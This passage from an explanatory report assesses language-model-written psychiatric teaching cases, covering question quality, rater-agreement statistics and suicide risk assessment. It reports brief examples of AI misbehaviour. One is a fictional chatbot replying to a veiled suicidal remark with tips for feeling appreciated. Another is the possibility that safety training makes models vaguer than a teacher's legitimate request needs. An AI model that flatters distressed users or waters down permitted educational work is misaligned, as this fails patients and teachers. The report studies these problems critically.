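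Yanagita and colleagues had told the model to play a cooperative patient who answers clearly. That suits a beginner who is practising how to take a history. In psychiatry, such a patient can remove the difficulty, because a suspicious patient may say very little to a doctor. Daniel might deny everything in the clinic after typing it all out to the chatbot the night before. A good case would let the two accounts differ, and the prompt has to specify this, since a model told only to be realistic may well have him tell the doctor and the chatbot the same story.

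When a case is written as a patient's chat with a chatbot, the model sometimes has to make the fictional chatbot wrong in a believable way, then write an explanation that doesn't repeat the mistake. The dialogue study didn't test this, and it doesn't come up in a consultation, where the doctor's lines should be as accurate as possible. One likely failure is that the chatbot flatters the patient so much that any student spots the problem. Another is that it lists the patient's symptoms and suggests the diagnosis, which gives away the answer to the exam question.

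### One right answer and three wrong ones

The psychiatrists who liked GPT-4's cases liked its questions much less. Ozel and colleagues had the model write five questions for each case, 60 in all, and each got two ratings.

| What the psychiatrists looked for | Ratings that found it |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | 86 of 120 (72%) |
| Plausible wrong answers | 91 of 120 (76%) |
| Suitable difficulty | 75 of 120 (63%) |

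The other 34 ratings in the first row are objections from two psychiatrists, who may have objected to some of the same questions. At least one of them therefore objected to between 17 and 34 questions, or 28% to 57% of the total. That is far too many for an exam, where a student with a defensible answer would lose the mark.

A question usually ends up with a second defensible answer because the case leaves out a fact. If Daniel's vignette gives the six weeks and the hidden messages but omits whether he hears voices, a student can reasonably answer "schizophreniform disorder." The model may have omitted the fact because the prompt had already named the intended diagnosis, so the model didn't need it. Human authors also leave out facts because they already know the diagnosis.

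Human-written options have their own faults. Eight family doctors in the study by Chaudhari and colleagues rated questions without knowing who had written them. They found the options mutually exclusive in only 60% of ratings for expert-written questions, against 55% for those GPT-4 wrote from the ten-part prompt. An expert's editing did not raise the figure, which was 46% for the edited questions. (Options can overlap and still leave one best answer, so this is a milder fault than having two correct ones.)

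*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* explains that wrong options, or distractors, should reflect common misconceptions, reasoning errors or near-miss decisions, so that they attract people who don't quite understand. For example, a teacher who has heard students call every sleepless patient manic would put mania among Daniel's options.

Students can also find the right answer without any psychiatry if the wording gives it away. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical questions with images, lists such cues, and several could easily turn up in a question about Daniel:

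| Cue | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The right option is longer or more precise | "Delusional disorder without other psychotic symptoms", next to "Mania" |
| The right option repeats a word from the case | The case mentions his "delusion", and only one option contains "delusional" |
| Only one option fits the grammar | The question ends in "a", and every wrong option starts with a vowel |
| A wrong option is absurd | "Asthma" |

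Exam writers left such clues long before language models. In 839 questions from official Spanish exams for entry to specialist training, always picking the longest option was correct 34.6% of the time, against 25% by chance, according to *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*. Models leave clues too, and a careful prompt may not prevent them. Zouakia and colleagues found leading cues in the vignettes under all three set-ups, with average scores of only 2.4 to 3 out of 5 on that point. One vignette included an instruction to identify the risks of telemedicine, followed by the kinds of risk in brackets.

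Asking a second model for better distractors may not help. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models wrote similar wrong answers, which were generally unlike the ones people wrote. A teacher's memory of what students get wrong is probably a better source.

### The explanation and the marking scheme

The explanation tells students why one answer is right and the others are wrong. A weak distractor makes the question easier, but an error in the explanation, such as simply blaming the chatbot for the psychosis, does more harm because students may remember it.

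An explanation can also be good psychiatry but not match the case, for example by saying that Daniel's grandiosity rules out a diagnosis when the vignette never mentions grandiosity. Szychowiak and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch when they compared five exam stations written by GPT-4o with five that a teacher had written on the same objectives. Seven assessors, who did not know the origin of each station, judged whether it was good enough for students. A majority approved each of the teacher's five stations but only one of GPT-4o's. Most of GPT-4o's scenarios were realistic enough. Much of the problem was that some of its marking grids did not match the learning objectives or the facts of the case.

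Five pairs are a small sample, none of the topics was psychiatric, and one teacher wrote both the prompt and the human stations. Some of the complaints were about a badly generated chest X-ray, which a psychiatric vignette would seldom need. But Zouakia and colleagues also describe a mismatch, in a station where the patient receives a message on a secure messaging platform in the vignette but owns neither a smartphone nor a computer in the script.

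Szychowiak and colleagues suggest that teachers write the marking grid first and have the model write a case to fit it. For a multiple-choice vignette, the teacher would start with the explanation, writing down why Daniel has delusional disorder and what would have changed the diagnosis. The model would then write the story, which is the part it does best, and would have to include each of those facts. Usually, the model invents a patient first and then has to justify the diagnosis.

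### Which faults newer models still have

GPT-3.5 wrote the concordance tests, GPT-4 the psychiatric questions, and GPT-4o the dialogues and exam stations. All three models are older than GPT-5 Pro, and some of their faults are probably smaller in newer models. The best evidence on which ones comes from neurology. In *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven recent models write 60 questions each.

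Format is no longer much of a problem, since all 420 questions had the required parts after at most one correction. Factual accuracy now depends heavily on the model. The answer marked correct was correct in 98% of Claude-5's questions and 95% of GPT-5.6's, but in only 62% of Doubao-2.1's.

Distractors have improved less, if at all. Their median score was only 2 or 3 out of 5 for every model, although the prompt included instructions to make the wrong answers plausible and avoid giving clues. Writing a good distractor requires predicting the mistakes a half-informed student would make, which takes more than knowing the right answer.

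The two clinicians who rated the epilepsy questions judged only two of the 420 usable without changes. This is limited evidence against the models because a question needed the top mark to count, each model had one attempt, and there were no human-written questions for comparison. The family doctors in the study by Chaudhari and colleagues gave even expert-written questions their top mark in only 14% of ratings. *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation* also used a structured prompt, and its five models, among them ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, got generally high ratings for usability. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, a review that pooled earlier studies, concluded with very low certainty that GPT-4's questions may be about as good as human ones.

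GPT-5 Pro probably made fewer factual slips in the WVU cases than GPT-4 or GPT-4o would have, and its extra computation may have helped it keep the history, chat and explanation consistent. Its distractors, the wrong answers offered in the exam question, are more likely to be weak. The four domains that WVU Today listed include language and accuracy of diagnosis, which models handle well, but none is specifically for the exam question and its distractors.

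## How the quality of such cases is measured

Researchers can judge a generated case by asking experts to rate it, as the WVU team did, or by giving its question to students and analysing their answers. Each method reveals faults that the other misses. An expert may notice that a case about a depressed patient never raises suicide, while students' answers show whether a wrong option misleads any of them.

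Expert rating is more common than trying the material on students. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* covers 15 health professions studies found in a search up to November 2024. Thirteen of them used expert panels, eight gave the questions to students, and only five compared the models' questions with ones written by people.

### Agreement between raters

We learn little about a case from a rating if another qualified person would have given a very different one. The simplest check is to count how often two raters agree, but this can be badly misleading when most cases are good.

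Two psychiatrists can have a fairly high rate of agreement without agreeing on which cases are unsafe. Suppose they each sort the same 20 cases into safe and unsafe, and each calls two cases unsafe, with no overlap between their choices. They agree on 16 of the 20 cases, or 80%, but both called all 16 safe.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

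kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each call 90% of cases safe at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. In a guide to these statistics for health researchers, McHugh advises placing little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60.

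When raters score cases on a scale, researchers often measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases rather than from differences between the raters or random error. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation comes from real differences between the cases, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

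Psychiatrists can agree much less than that when they judge AI text. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 replies from four AI models, including GPT-5, to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with a written description for every point, and they had practised together for 90 minutes. Even so, the ICC ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

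Much of the disagreement was about standards. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 and later explained that a high mark required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2, so averaging their marks gives those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

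The low ICCs probably overstate the disagreement between raters a little. If all the replies are about equally good, small differences between raters will outweigh the differences between replies, and the ICC will be low even though the scores are close. On average, the psychiatrists' scores were about half a point from their shared mean. The ICC could be low for the same reason with the WVU vignettes if nearly all of them scored 4 or 5, so a journal article on such ratings should report the spread of the scores as well as the ICC.

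### What an average can hide

Averaging the raters' scores reduces random error. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the overall ICC rose from 0.27 for a single psychiatrist to 0.53 for the average of all three. But averaging works badly when one rater sees a serious fault that the others miss.

Averaging safety ratings can hide a faulty case. If three psychiatrists give a case 5, 4 and 2 out of 5 for safety, the average is 3.7, which looks decent. But the 2 may come from the only rater who noticed that the patient has been giving away her belongings and that the explanation never mentions suicide. If the other 29 cases in the set average 4.5, the whole set still averages 4.5 after rounding.

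Marc Succi, a physician at Mass General Brigham, pointed out in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* that an average score can hide a model's very poor performance in one domain when it does well in the others. The WVU team avoided this by judging safety separately from language, diagnosis and educational value. A single overall mark might have hidden the safety concerns behind the good language.

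One alternative is to set a minimum score. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) groups experts' scores of 1 and 2 as inadequate and 3 to 5 as adequate. A teacher could use the same cut-off and send a case back for revision whenever any rater scores its safety as inadequate. The case with scores of 5, 4 and 2 would then go back, though it would have passed a majority vote. However, one very strict rater could send back nearly every case, as the psychiatrist who gave so many 2s would have done. For safety, that drawback is probably worth accepting, provided the raters then discuss the case.

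### No faults in 30 cases

If the raters find no serious fault in any of 30 cases, the model's true fault rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained why to surgeons, some of whom had reported series of operations without a single disaster. Let *p* be the share of faulty cases among all those the model would write from its instructions. The chance that one case is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

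(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When a sample of more than about 30 cases contains no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30 cases, the rule gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. A run of 30 cases without a fault would happen only 4% of the time if 10% of the model's cases were faulty, but 21% of the time if 5% were, so such a run can't rule out a 5% fault rate. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 cases without a fault.

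The limit assumes that the cases are independent. A model that writes 30 cases from one prompt may produce five versions each of six patients, and if one version omits the risk of suicide, the other four may well omit it too. In the worst case, the set gives no more information than six independent cases, for which the exact limit is 39%. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a similar problem, since many children in those trials had received the varnish several times. It gives the limit under different assumptions about how alike the repeated treatments of one child were.

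The rule also holds only if the raters notice every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If psychiatrists catch only half of the faulty cases, the limit for 30 cases roughly doubles, to 19%.

The 30 is only an illustration, because WVU Today did not give the number of vignettes. The count for safety problems may not be zero, because the raters had concerns about safety. The rule would be more useful for a claim such as "none of the diagnoses was wrong", if the WVU team made such a claim and said how many cases it covered.

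### What the WVU ratings can establish

The high scores are decent evidence that GPT-5 Pro can write psychiatric cases that experienced teachers find accurate and useful. If the model had gotten diagnoses wrong or written incoherent histories, three senior psychiatrists would very probably have noticed. But without a case count or human-written cases for comparison, the ratings can't show how often the model fails or whether a psychiatrist would write better cases.

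Even perfect agreement between the raters would be weaker evidence of a case's quality than it looks, because colleagues in one department tend to share habits and may all miss the same omission. Adding raters from two or three other hospitals would help more than adding more from WVU.

As co-leader, Zheng had an interest in the study's success, but he was evidently willing to criticise the cases, since he raised the safety concerns with WVU Today. If the team published his scores separately and they were no higher than those of Chandran and Elswick, his role in the study would matter much less.

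The design is reasonable for a first test. Three teachers can read a set of vignettes without exposing any student to an unchecked error, and if they had found the cases poor, there would have been little point in going further. Human-written cases for comparison may also have been hard to find on such a new subject. Experts are the right people to judge some of the most important qualities. Zheng wants the cases to match the department's teaching goals, for example, and he can't determine whether they do by analyzing students' answers.

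### What students' answers add

After students answer a question, teachers usually calculate two numbers. The first, item difficulty, is the share of students who answer correctly. If 100 students answer the question about Daniel and 62 choose delusional disorder, its difficulty is 0.62. Despite the name, a higher value means an easier question.

Item discrimination is how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. The teacher ranks the students by total exam score and compares the top 27% with the bottom 27%. If 23 of the top 27 students got Daniel's question right and 11 of the bottom 27 did, the discrimination index is 23/27 − 11/27, or 0.44. By the standards in Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, 0.40 or more is excellent and below 0.20 is poor.

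A negative index means the weaker students did better, which often points to a fault in the question. For example, if Daniel's vignette left out whether he hears voices, the best students might see that schizophreniform disorder was possible and lose the mark, while the others picked the obvious answer.

Very easy questions always discriminate poorly. If 95 of the 100 students answer correctly, the highest possible index is 27/27 − 22/27, or 0.19, which occurs when all five who are wrong belong to the bottom group. Such a question may still be worth asking. If every student knew to ask a severely depressed patient about suicide, a question testing this would have a discrimination of zero, but the teacher would be delighted.

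These numbers are also reliable only when the class is fairly large. Among ten residents, the top and bottom groups would have about three people each, and one lucky guess would move the index by a third. WVU would probably need an entire year group of medical students to test its questions this way.

### Why the studies of students disagree

The result least favourable to AI comes from paediatrics. Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, gave 159 Australian medical students a practice exam with 25 questions from Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and 25 by a consultant paediatrician. Mean discrimination was 0.19 for the AI questions and 0.29 for the human ones. Fourteen of the AI questions scored below 0.20, including three with negative scores, compared with six of the human ones. Weak distractors probably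 contributed. Of the 100 wrong options Copilot wrote, 47 were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, compared with 35 of the paediatrician's 100.

The gap was largest among the worst questions. The five worst AI questions averaged −0.07, compared with 0.11 for the paediatrician's five worst, while the five best averaged 0.44 and 0.49 respectively. A teacher who threw out the worst questions would therefore remove much of the difference.

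In anaesthesiology, Hölzing and colleagues found almost no difference in discrimination between questions by faculty and questions by a GPT model. The team had trained the model further on the department's lecture slides, past exams and other material. In Würzburg, 157 students sat a regular exam with 15 questions from each source. Mean discrimination was 0.08 for the model's questions and 0.09 for the faculty's, excluding one faculty question that the researchers dropped because its index was −0.22. With that question included, the faculty's average would have been about 0.07.

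But neither set of questions did much to separate stronger students from weaker ones. Nine of the 14 remaining faculty questions and six of the model's 15 were each answered correctly by more than 90% of the students. An exam this easy could hardly have shown that one set was better at separating students than the other, so it is weak evidence that the model matched the faculty.

Two studies with GPT-4o are more encouraging. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) tested 82 students and 46 physicians on medical imaging and radiation oncology. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026) tested 145 students on neurophysiology.

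| Study | Source of the AI questions | Correct answers (AI / human) | Discrimination (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | Free Copilot, short prompt | 66% / 59% | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | GPT model trained on local teaching material | 79% / 81% | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| Linde and colleagues | GPT-4o, with experts screening the questions | 67% / 65% | 0.29 / 0.27 |
| Laupichler and colleagues | GPT-4o, with an expert checking accuracy | 77% / 48% | 0.29 / 0.30 |

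(The last two studies measured discrimination as the correlation between a question and the test score, so their figures are comparable only within a row.)

*Can AI Write MCQs?*, a study from nursing education, lists several things that make such results hard to compare, including the model, the prompt, the subject, the students' level and the evaluation method. The prompt is a likely reason in paediatrics, where Knight and colleagues asked Copilot for 20 questions on common topics suitable for fourth-year students, with no source material and no instructions about the wrong answers. They then selected questions for accuracy and coverage, not for quality. Linde and colleagues had experts screen the drafts and prompted GPT-4o again for two of the 24 topics because neither of its first two attempts was suitable.

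Chance also matters, because each study had only 15 to 25 questions per author. In the paediatric study, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap in discrimination runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, a range that includes both trivial and large differences. The human authors also varied. One paediatrician wrote all the human questions in the Australian study, and another might have done better or worse.

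None of the four studies tested GPT-5 Pro or psychiatric cases. They suggest that a model's questions can perform about as well as a teacher's when a person prepares the task and checks the results. It is less clear whether experts can identify the good questions by reading them. Four experts who rated 24 questions for Linde and colleagues barely agreed on which were better, with an ICC of 0.18 for suitability and 0.07 for teaching quality.

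### What an "AI-generated" label does

People may also judge a question differently because they think an AI wrote it. Laupichler and colleagues tested this by mislabelling half of the questions in their neurophysiology exam. GPT-4o wrote 20 questions and a lecturer at Bonn wrote the other 20. The researchers divided them into two blocks, each with ten questions from each source, and labelled one block as the work of a medical educator and the other as the work of ChatGPT. The students answered every question and rated its wording and its relevance to their upcoming exam on seven-point scales.

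The ChatGPT label lowered students' ratings of a question's wording, whoever had really written it, and slightly lowered their ratings of its relevance. The effect on wording was small, with average scores between 5.4 and 5.8 out of 7 for every combination of label and true author. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on the students' attitudes to AI or on how much they said they knew about it.

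The students also rated the questions that GPT-4o had actually written as more relevant than the lecturer's. Laupichler and colleagues suggest the reason was that GPT-4o's questions were easier, and students may think better of a question they can answer. If so, neither the label nor the higher relevance rating had much to do with the quality of the question.

At WVU, at least Zheng must have known that a model had written the vignettes. If psychiatrists react as the Bonn students did, this knowledge would have slightly lowered the scores he gave, while his stake in the study could have raised them. The team could reduce both effects by mixing the model's cases with some by human authors and asking outside psychiatrists to rate them without knowing who or what wrote each one.

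## Safety content in a teaching case

The patients in the WVU cases are fictional, so the safety concern is for the real patients trainees will treat later. A student who reads a dozen cases of severe depression in which nobody asks about suicide may come to think they only need to make the diagnosis.

Zheng's example of the severely depressed chatbot user was of this kind, and he told WVU Today that the team wants trainees to assess patient safety first. WVU Today did not define the "safety and ethics" domain further. A rater could also reasonably mark a case down for describing self-harm in needless detail, or for including dangerous advice from the fictional chatbot that the explanation never corrects. Omissions are easier to miss than these faults, especially in a case that is otherwise well written.

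### What a risk assessment covers

A risk assessment is a clinician's structured judgement of whether a patient may harm themselves or others, and what to do about it. According to Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, clinicians combine interviews, psychological tests, medical history and social circumstances to identify both risk factors and protective factors, which make harm less likely. The main parts are these:

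| Part | What the clinician wants to know |
|---|---|
| Thoughts | Does the patient think about death or suicide, and how often? |
| Intent | Does the patient mean to act, and is there a plan? |
| History | Are there earlier attempts, recent losses, heavy drinking, or suicides in the family? |
| Protective factors | Who or what gives the patient a reason to stay alive and accept help? |
| Danger to others | Does the patient think of hurting anyone, or look after someone who may now go without care? |
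| Level of care | Can the patient safely go home today? |
| Follow-up | Who will see the patient next, when, and what should happen if things get worse before then? |

In a suicide risk assessment, some answers count more than others. The Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk covers 16 risk factors. Hopelessness, depression, a suicide plan, a recent loss and a previous attempt score three points each, and the other 11 score one point each. A total of 4 or less is low risk, 5 to 8 is moderate, 9 to 11 is high, and 12 or more is very high.

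Clinicians cannot predict from a risk score which patients will die by suicide. Vowels and colleagues note that even structured professional judgement predicts it with only modest accuracy. A good teaching case therefore presents the risk assessment as a way to decide what care the patient needs now.

### A correct diagnosis with the risk left out

*The following case is invented.*

> Ruth, a 52-year-old school librarian, separated from her husband two months ago. For seven weeks she has felt low nearly all day and enjoyed nothing. She wakes at four, has lost six kilos, can't follow a page of a novel and no longer answers her friends. She has never had a period of unusually high mood. Most nights she talks to a chatbot. Last week she told it that everyone would get on fine without her, and it offered tips for feeling more appreciated. What is the most likely diagnosis?

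The answer is major depressive disorder. Suppose the explanation lists the supporting symptoms and correctly rules out bipolar disorder. The case would deserve good marks for language and diagnosis, and many teachers would find it useful. But Ruth's remark to the chatbot may hint at suicide, and neither the chatbot nor the explanation addresses it. Vowels and colleagues point out that patients often disclose risk indirectly.

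On the nurses' scale, Ruth scores seven points, which is moderate risk: three for depression, three for the separation and one for withdrawing from her friends. If the vignette also gave her a plan and a previous suicide attempt, she would score 13, which is very high risk. Her diagnosis would be the same, but instead of perhaps going home with an appointment, she would need an immediate assessment and might need a hospital bed.

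A reviewer could repair the case without touching the diagnosis, by adding a paragraph such as this:

> When the doctor asks, Ruth says that most evenings she thinks about being dead, and that she has twice wondered about suicide. She has no plan, does not intend to act and has never harmed herself. She wants to be there for her 16-year-old daughter, who lives with her. She has no thoughts of hurting anyone. Her sister lives nearby and has offered to stay.

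A second question could be what the doctor should arrange. Given these facts, a reasonable answer is treatment at home with the sister's help, another appointment within days, and an agreed plan for getting urgent help if the thoughts grow stronger. A wrong option could be telling Ruth to stop using the chatbot and come back in six weeks, which would attract students who think the chatbot is the main problem. The explanation should state which facts would have made hospital the better choice, and that the chatbot's reply missed the point of what Ruth wrote.

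If every case ended with "She denies suicidal thoughts," students would soon learn to skip the sentence, although adding it would be a quicker fix and would satisfy a checklist.

Sometimes the gap is deliberate. A teacher of residents might keep the first version of Ruth's case and ask, "What else do you need to know before she goes home?" The missing assessment is the answer, so including it would ruin the exercise. The explanation usually shows whether the gap is deliberate, because a writer who left it on purpose will have named the missing questions there. Hu's prompts asked for explanations, so the WVU raters could check, but WVU Today did not report how they scored a case whose risk was hidden on purpose. Without an agreed rule, one psychiatrist might give such a case a low mark for safety and another a high one.

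Multiple-choice questions like those in the WVU cases are badly suited to an exercise in which students must think to ask about suicidal thoughts themselves. Once that question is among the options, nearly every student will choose it, including those who would not have thought of it in the clinic.

### How well models judge risk when asked

Recent chatbots recognise most psychiatric emergencies when they are given the facts and asked how urgent the case is. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 of them, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, on 112 vignettes that the researchers had already assigned to one of four levels of urgency. For each test, another model rewrote the vignette as a message from the patient or a relative, containing all the facts needed for the decision, and the chatbot chose a level.

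| Correct level | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Self-care or routine appointment | 46% |
| Assessment within a week | 20% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% |

In 415 tests with emergency vignettes, the chatbots underrated the urgency 23 times (5.5%; 95% confidence interval, 1.8% to 15.9%). Each time, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The confidence interval is wide partly because the tests reused only 28 vignettes. Across all four urgency levels, 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent.

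An answer that overstates urgency would make a poor model answer, even if it seems the safer mistake. The repaired Ruth has suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent, so a doctor would have to choose between the middle levels of urgency. The chatbots did badly at those levels, and for assessment within a week they did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. If an AI model wrote the explanation for her case and recommended sending her straight to an emergency department, students could learn to do the same with every patient who mentions death.

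Some of these errors were matters of opinion. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time (kappa 0.50). They disagreed most about the middle levels. But even on vignettes where at least three quarters of the clinicians agreed, the chatbots were least accurate at the one-week level.

In the emergencies that the chatbots missed, Weilnhammer and colleagues found from the chatbots' reasons that they had often noticed a severe decline, or that the patient could no longer stay safe, but had chosen a lower level of urgency because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. A man with psychosis who has stopped eating and drinking may have no wish to die and still need help today. The researchers' list of risks included self-neglect, exploitation by others, accidents and danger to dependents, and a set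 of teaching cases should also cover more than suicide.

An older model made the opposite mistake. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text service for people up to age 25. All the users were female, and 25 transcripts came from each of the four risk levels on the nurses' scale. Four counsellors from the service's suicide prevention unit rated every transcript, and the team compared their ratings with those of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was already dated.

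When the prompt contained only the questions from the scale, Mixtral identified about 5% of the high-risk users and 6% of those at very high risk. It rated about half of the users who were at more than low risk as low risk. When the prompt also included examples of positive and negative answers, it identified 48% to 62% of the high-risk users, depending on the settings, but still only about 30% of those at very high risk. In one case it wrote that the user had confirmed having a suicide plan, but then concluded that she had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

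Mixtral's poor results are weak evidence about GPT-5 Pro, and the model may not be their only cause. Many of the transcripts ran to hundreds of messages, and the software passed on only the five excerpts that seemed most relevant, so the model may not have received some of the warning signs. Weilnhammer and colleagues put every relevant fact into one message, which makes the task much easier. Newer models have probably improved, but we can't tell by how much from comparing the two studies.

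### OpenAI's tests of its own models

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of how GPT-5 Instant, the fast model from the family that includes GPT-5 Pro, replies to people in distress. In difficult conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, 27.3% of the August 2025 version's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 92.6% after an update that October. In conversations about intent to self-harm, the figure rose from 87.4% to 93.3%.

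By 2026 OpenAI had moved on to longer tests, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes and every reply counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update of 6 August, compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT:

| Subject of the conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
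| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

(The figures are the share of replies that complied with policy.)

The share of unsafe replies in the self-harm tests tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. OpenAI built the test conversations around cases that its models handled badly, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. It saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. It also ran the tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which is far from how the Pro setting works.

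Still, a teacher can't assume that a newer model will be safer on this subject. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 recognised the same share of emergencies as GPT-5. But for the next large release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. A model that handles such conversations well should be more likely to notice Ruth's remark.

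General medical scores are of little help in judging safety content. HealthBench, a widely used test of 5,000 health conversations, contains 332 about mental health, and only 4.5% of those, or about 15, involve a suicidal crisis, according to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026). A model could fail all of these and its total score would hardly change.

OpenAI has since released a test of AI responses about mental health, described in its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The test has 1,215 invented conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Specialists wrote the marking criteria for each conversation, which include whether the model asks for missing context and judges the urgency correctly. Diario TI reported that models have improved but still have difficulty with both.

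### Why a model may leave risk out of a case

All of these tests present the model with a person who may be at risk. A model writing a vignette has to invent that person, and the case will include a risk assessment only if the prompt asks for one or the model adds it unasked. WVU Today's summary of Hu's prompts doesn't mention a risk assessment, though the full prompts may have asked for one. If they didn't, GPT-5 Pro could have written the first version of Ruth's case while following them perfectly.

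Research on a therapy chatbot called Amanda shows that a system can overlook risk that similar models detect when asked. Vowels and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet vignettes based on real people's experiences of suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse, and both models were good at identifying the type of risk. But in an earlier study, Amanda had recognised risk in only a minority of the cases where a human coder did. When one participant described severe anxiety, it asked no further questions. The team then added a second model solely to detect risk, and a third to carry out a structured assessment when the second found any. This system completed the full assessment in most simulated conversations. The two studies were not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a model detects risk more reliably when that is its assigned task.

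Weilnhammer and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they repeated their test with a prompt that did not mention triage or define the levels, and asked only for a sentence of advice on what to do next and when. The chatbots still recommended immediate help in 96% of emergencies, so they can recognise an emergency when the prompt doesn't use the word. But the prompt still asked what the person should do, which a request for a vignette and a diagnosis does not.

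Models can certainly write about risk on request. GPT-5.4 wrote all 112 vignettes for the triage test. The researchers specified the psychiatric problem, the type of risk and the urgency of each one, and a separate run of GPT-5.4 checked the drafts and returned the faulty ones for rewriting. One of the psychiatrists who designed the test then screened the finished vignettes and rejected none. Hu could try the same approach by adding a few lines to his prompt:

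> The case should state what the patient says about suicide, intent, past attempts and harming others, and what protects the patient. The writer should decide how urgently the patient needs care. The explanation should justify that decision from the facts of the case and name one fact that would change it.

Safety training might make it harder for a model to write a realistic suicidal patient. Transluce, an independent research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A teacher's request for a suicidal patient can look much like a request from someone in crisis, so a cautious model might make the patient's thoughts vaguer than the lesson needs. WVU Today did not report that this happened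 with GPT-5 Pro.

If the prompt worked, every case would contain a risk assessment, but the recommended level of care could still be wrong. The psychiatrist who checks the case should take the most care with patients like Ruth, who need more than routine care but are not in immediate danger, because the chatbots in the triage test made most of their mistakes below the emergency level.

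## What human supervision involves and how well it works

Psychiatrists can supervise AI-written cases by reading each one before class and correcting or discarding it, or by leading the class discussion and pointing out whatever is wrong or missing. WVU Today described the team's recommendations for the classroom, but not who should check a case beforehand or what would disqualify it.

A department needs both kinds of supervision. Students who see a case in an exam, or study it alone online, have only the earlier check to protect them. But a reviewer can't foresee everything students will misunderstand, and even a case with no errors can leave a student believing that every depressed patient should stop using chatbots.

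### The debriefing

According to WVU Today, the debriefing should cover diagnostic formulation, risk assessment and management, and advice on chatbot use. Discussing each topic would reveal different faults in cases like Daniel's and Ruth's.

When discussing the formulation, which explains why this patient has these symptoms now, a teacher might ask the class to defend Daniel's diagnosis fact by fact. If the vignette doesn't say whether he hears voices, someone will probably object. The class would also have to work out what role the chatbot played, which would give them reason to doubt an explanation that blames the chatbot alone for the delusion.

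To discuss risk, the teacher might ask what has to happen before Ruth goes home. Students can't answer from the first version of her case, and in trying to, they discover that no doctor has asked her about suicide. They also need to discuss management, because a student who remembers to ask about suicide can still send her to hospital unnecessarily, or home without an appointment.

Many students will want to tell the patient to stop using the chatbot. The teacher can ask what Ruth would do instead at four in the morning, or point out that Daniel might go on decoding schedules on paper. This is probably the hardest part to teach, because researchers have not established when a chatbot makes an illness worse.

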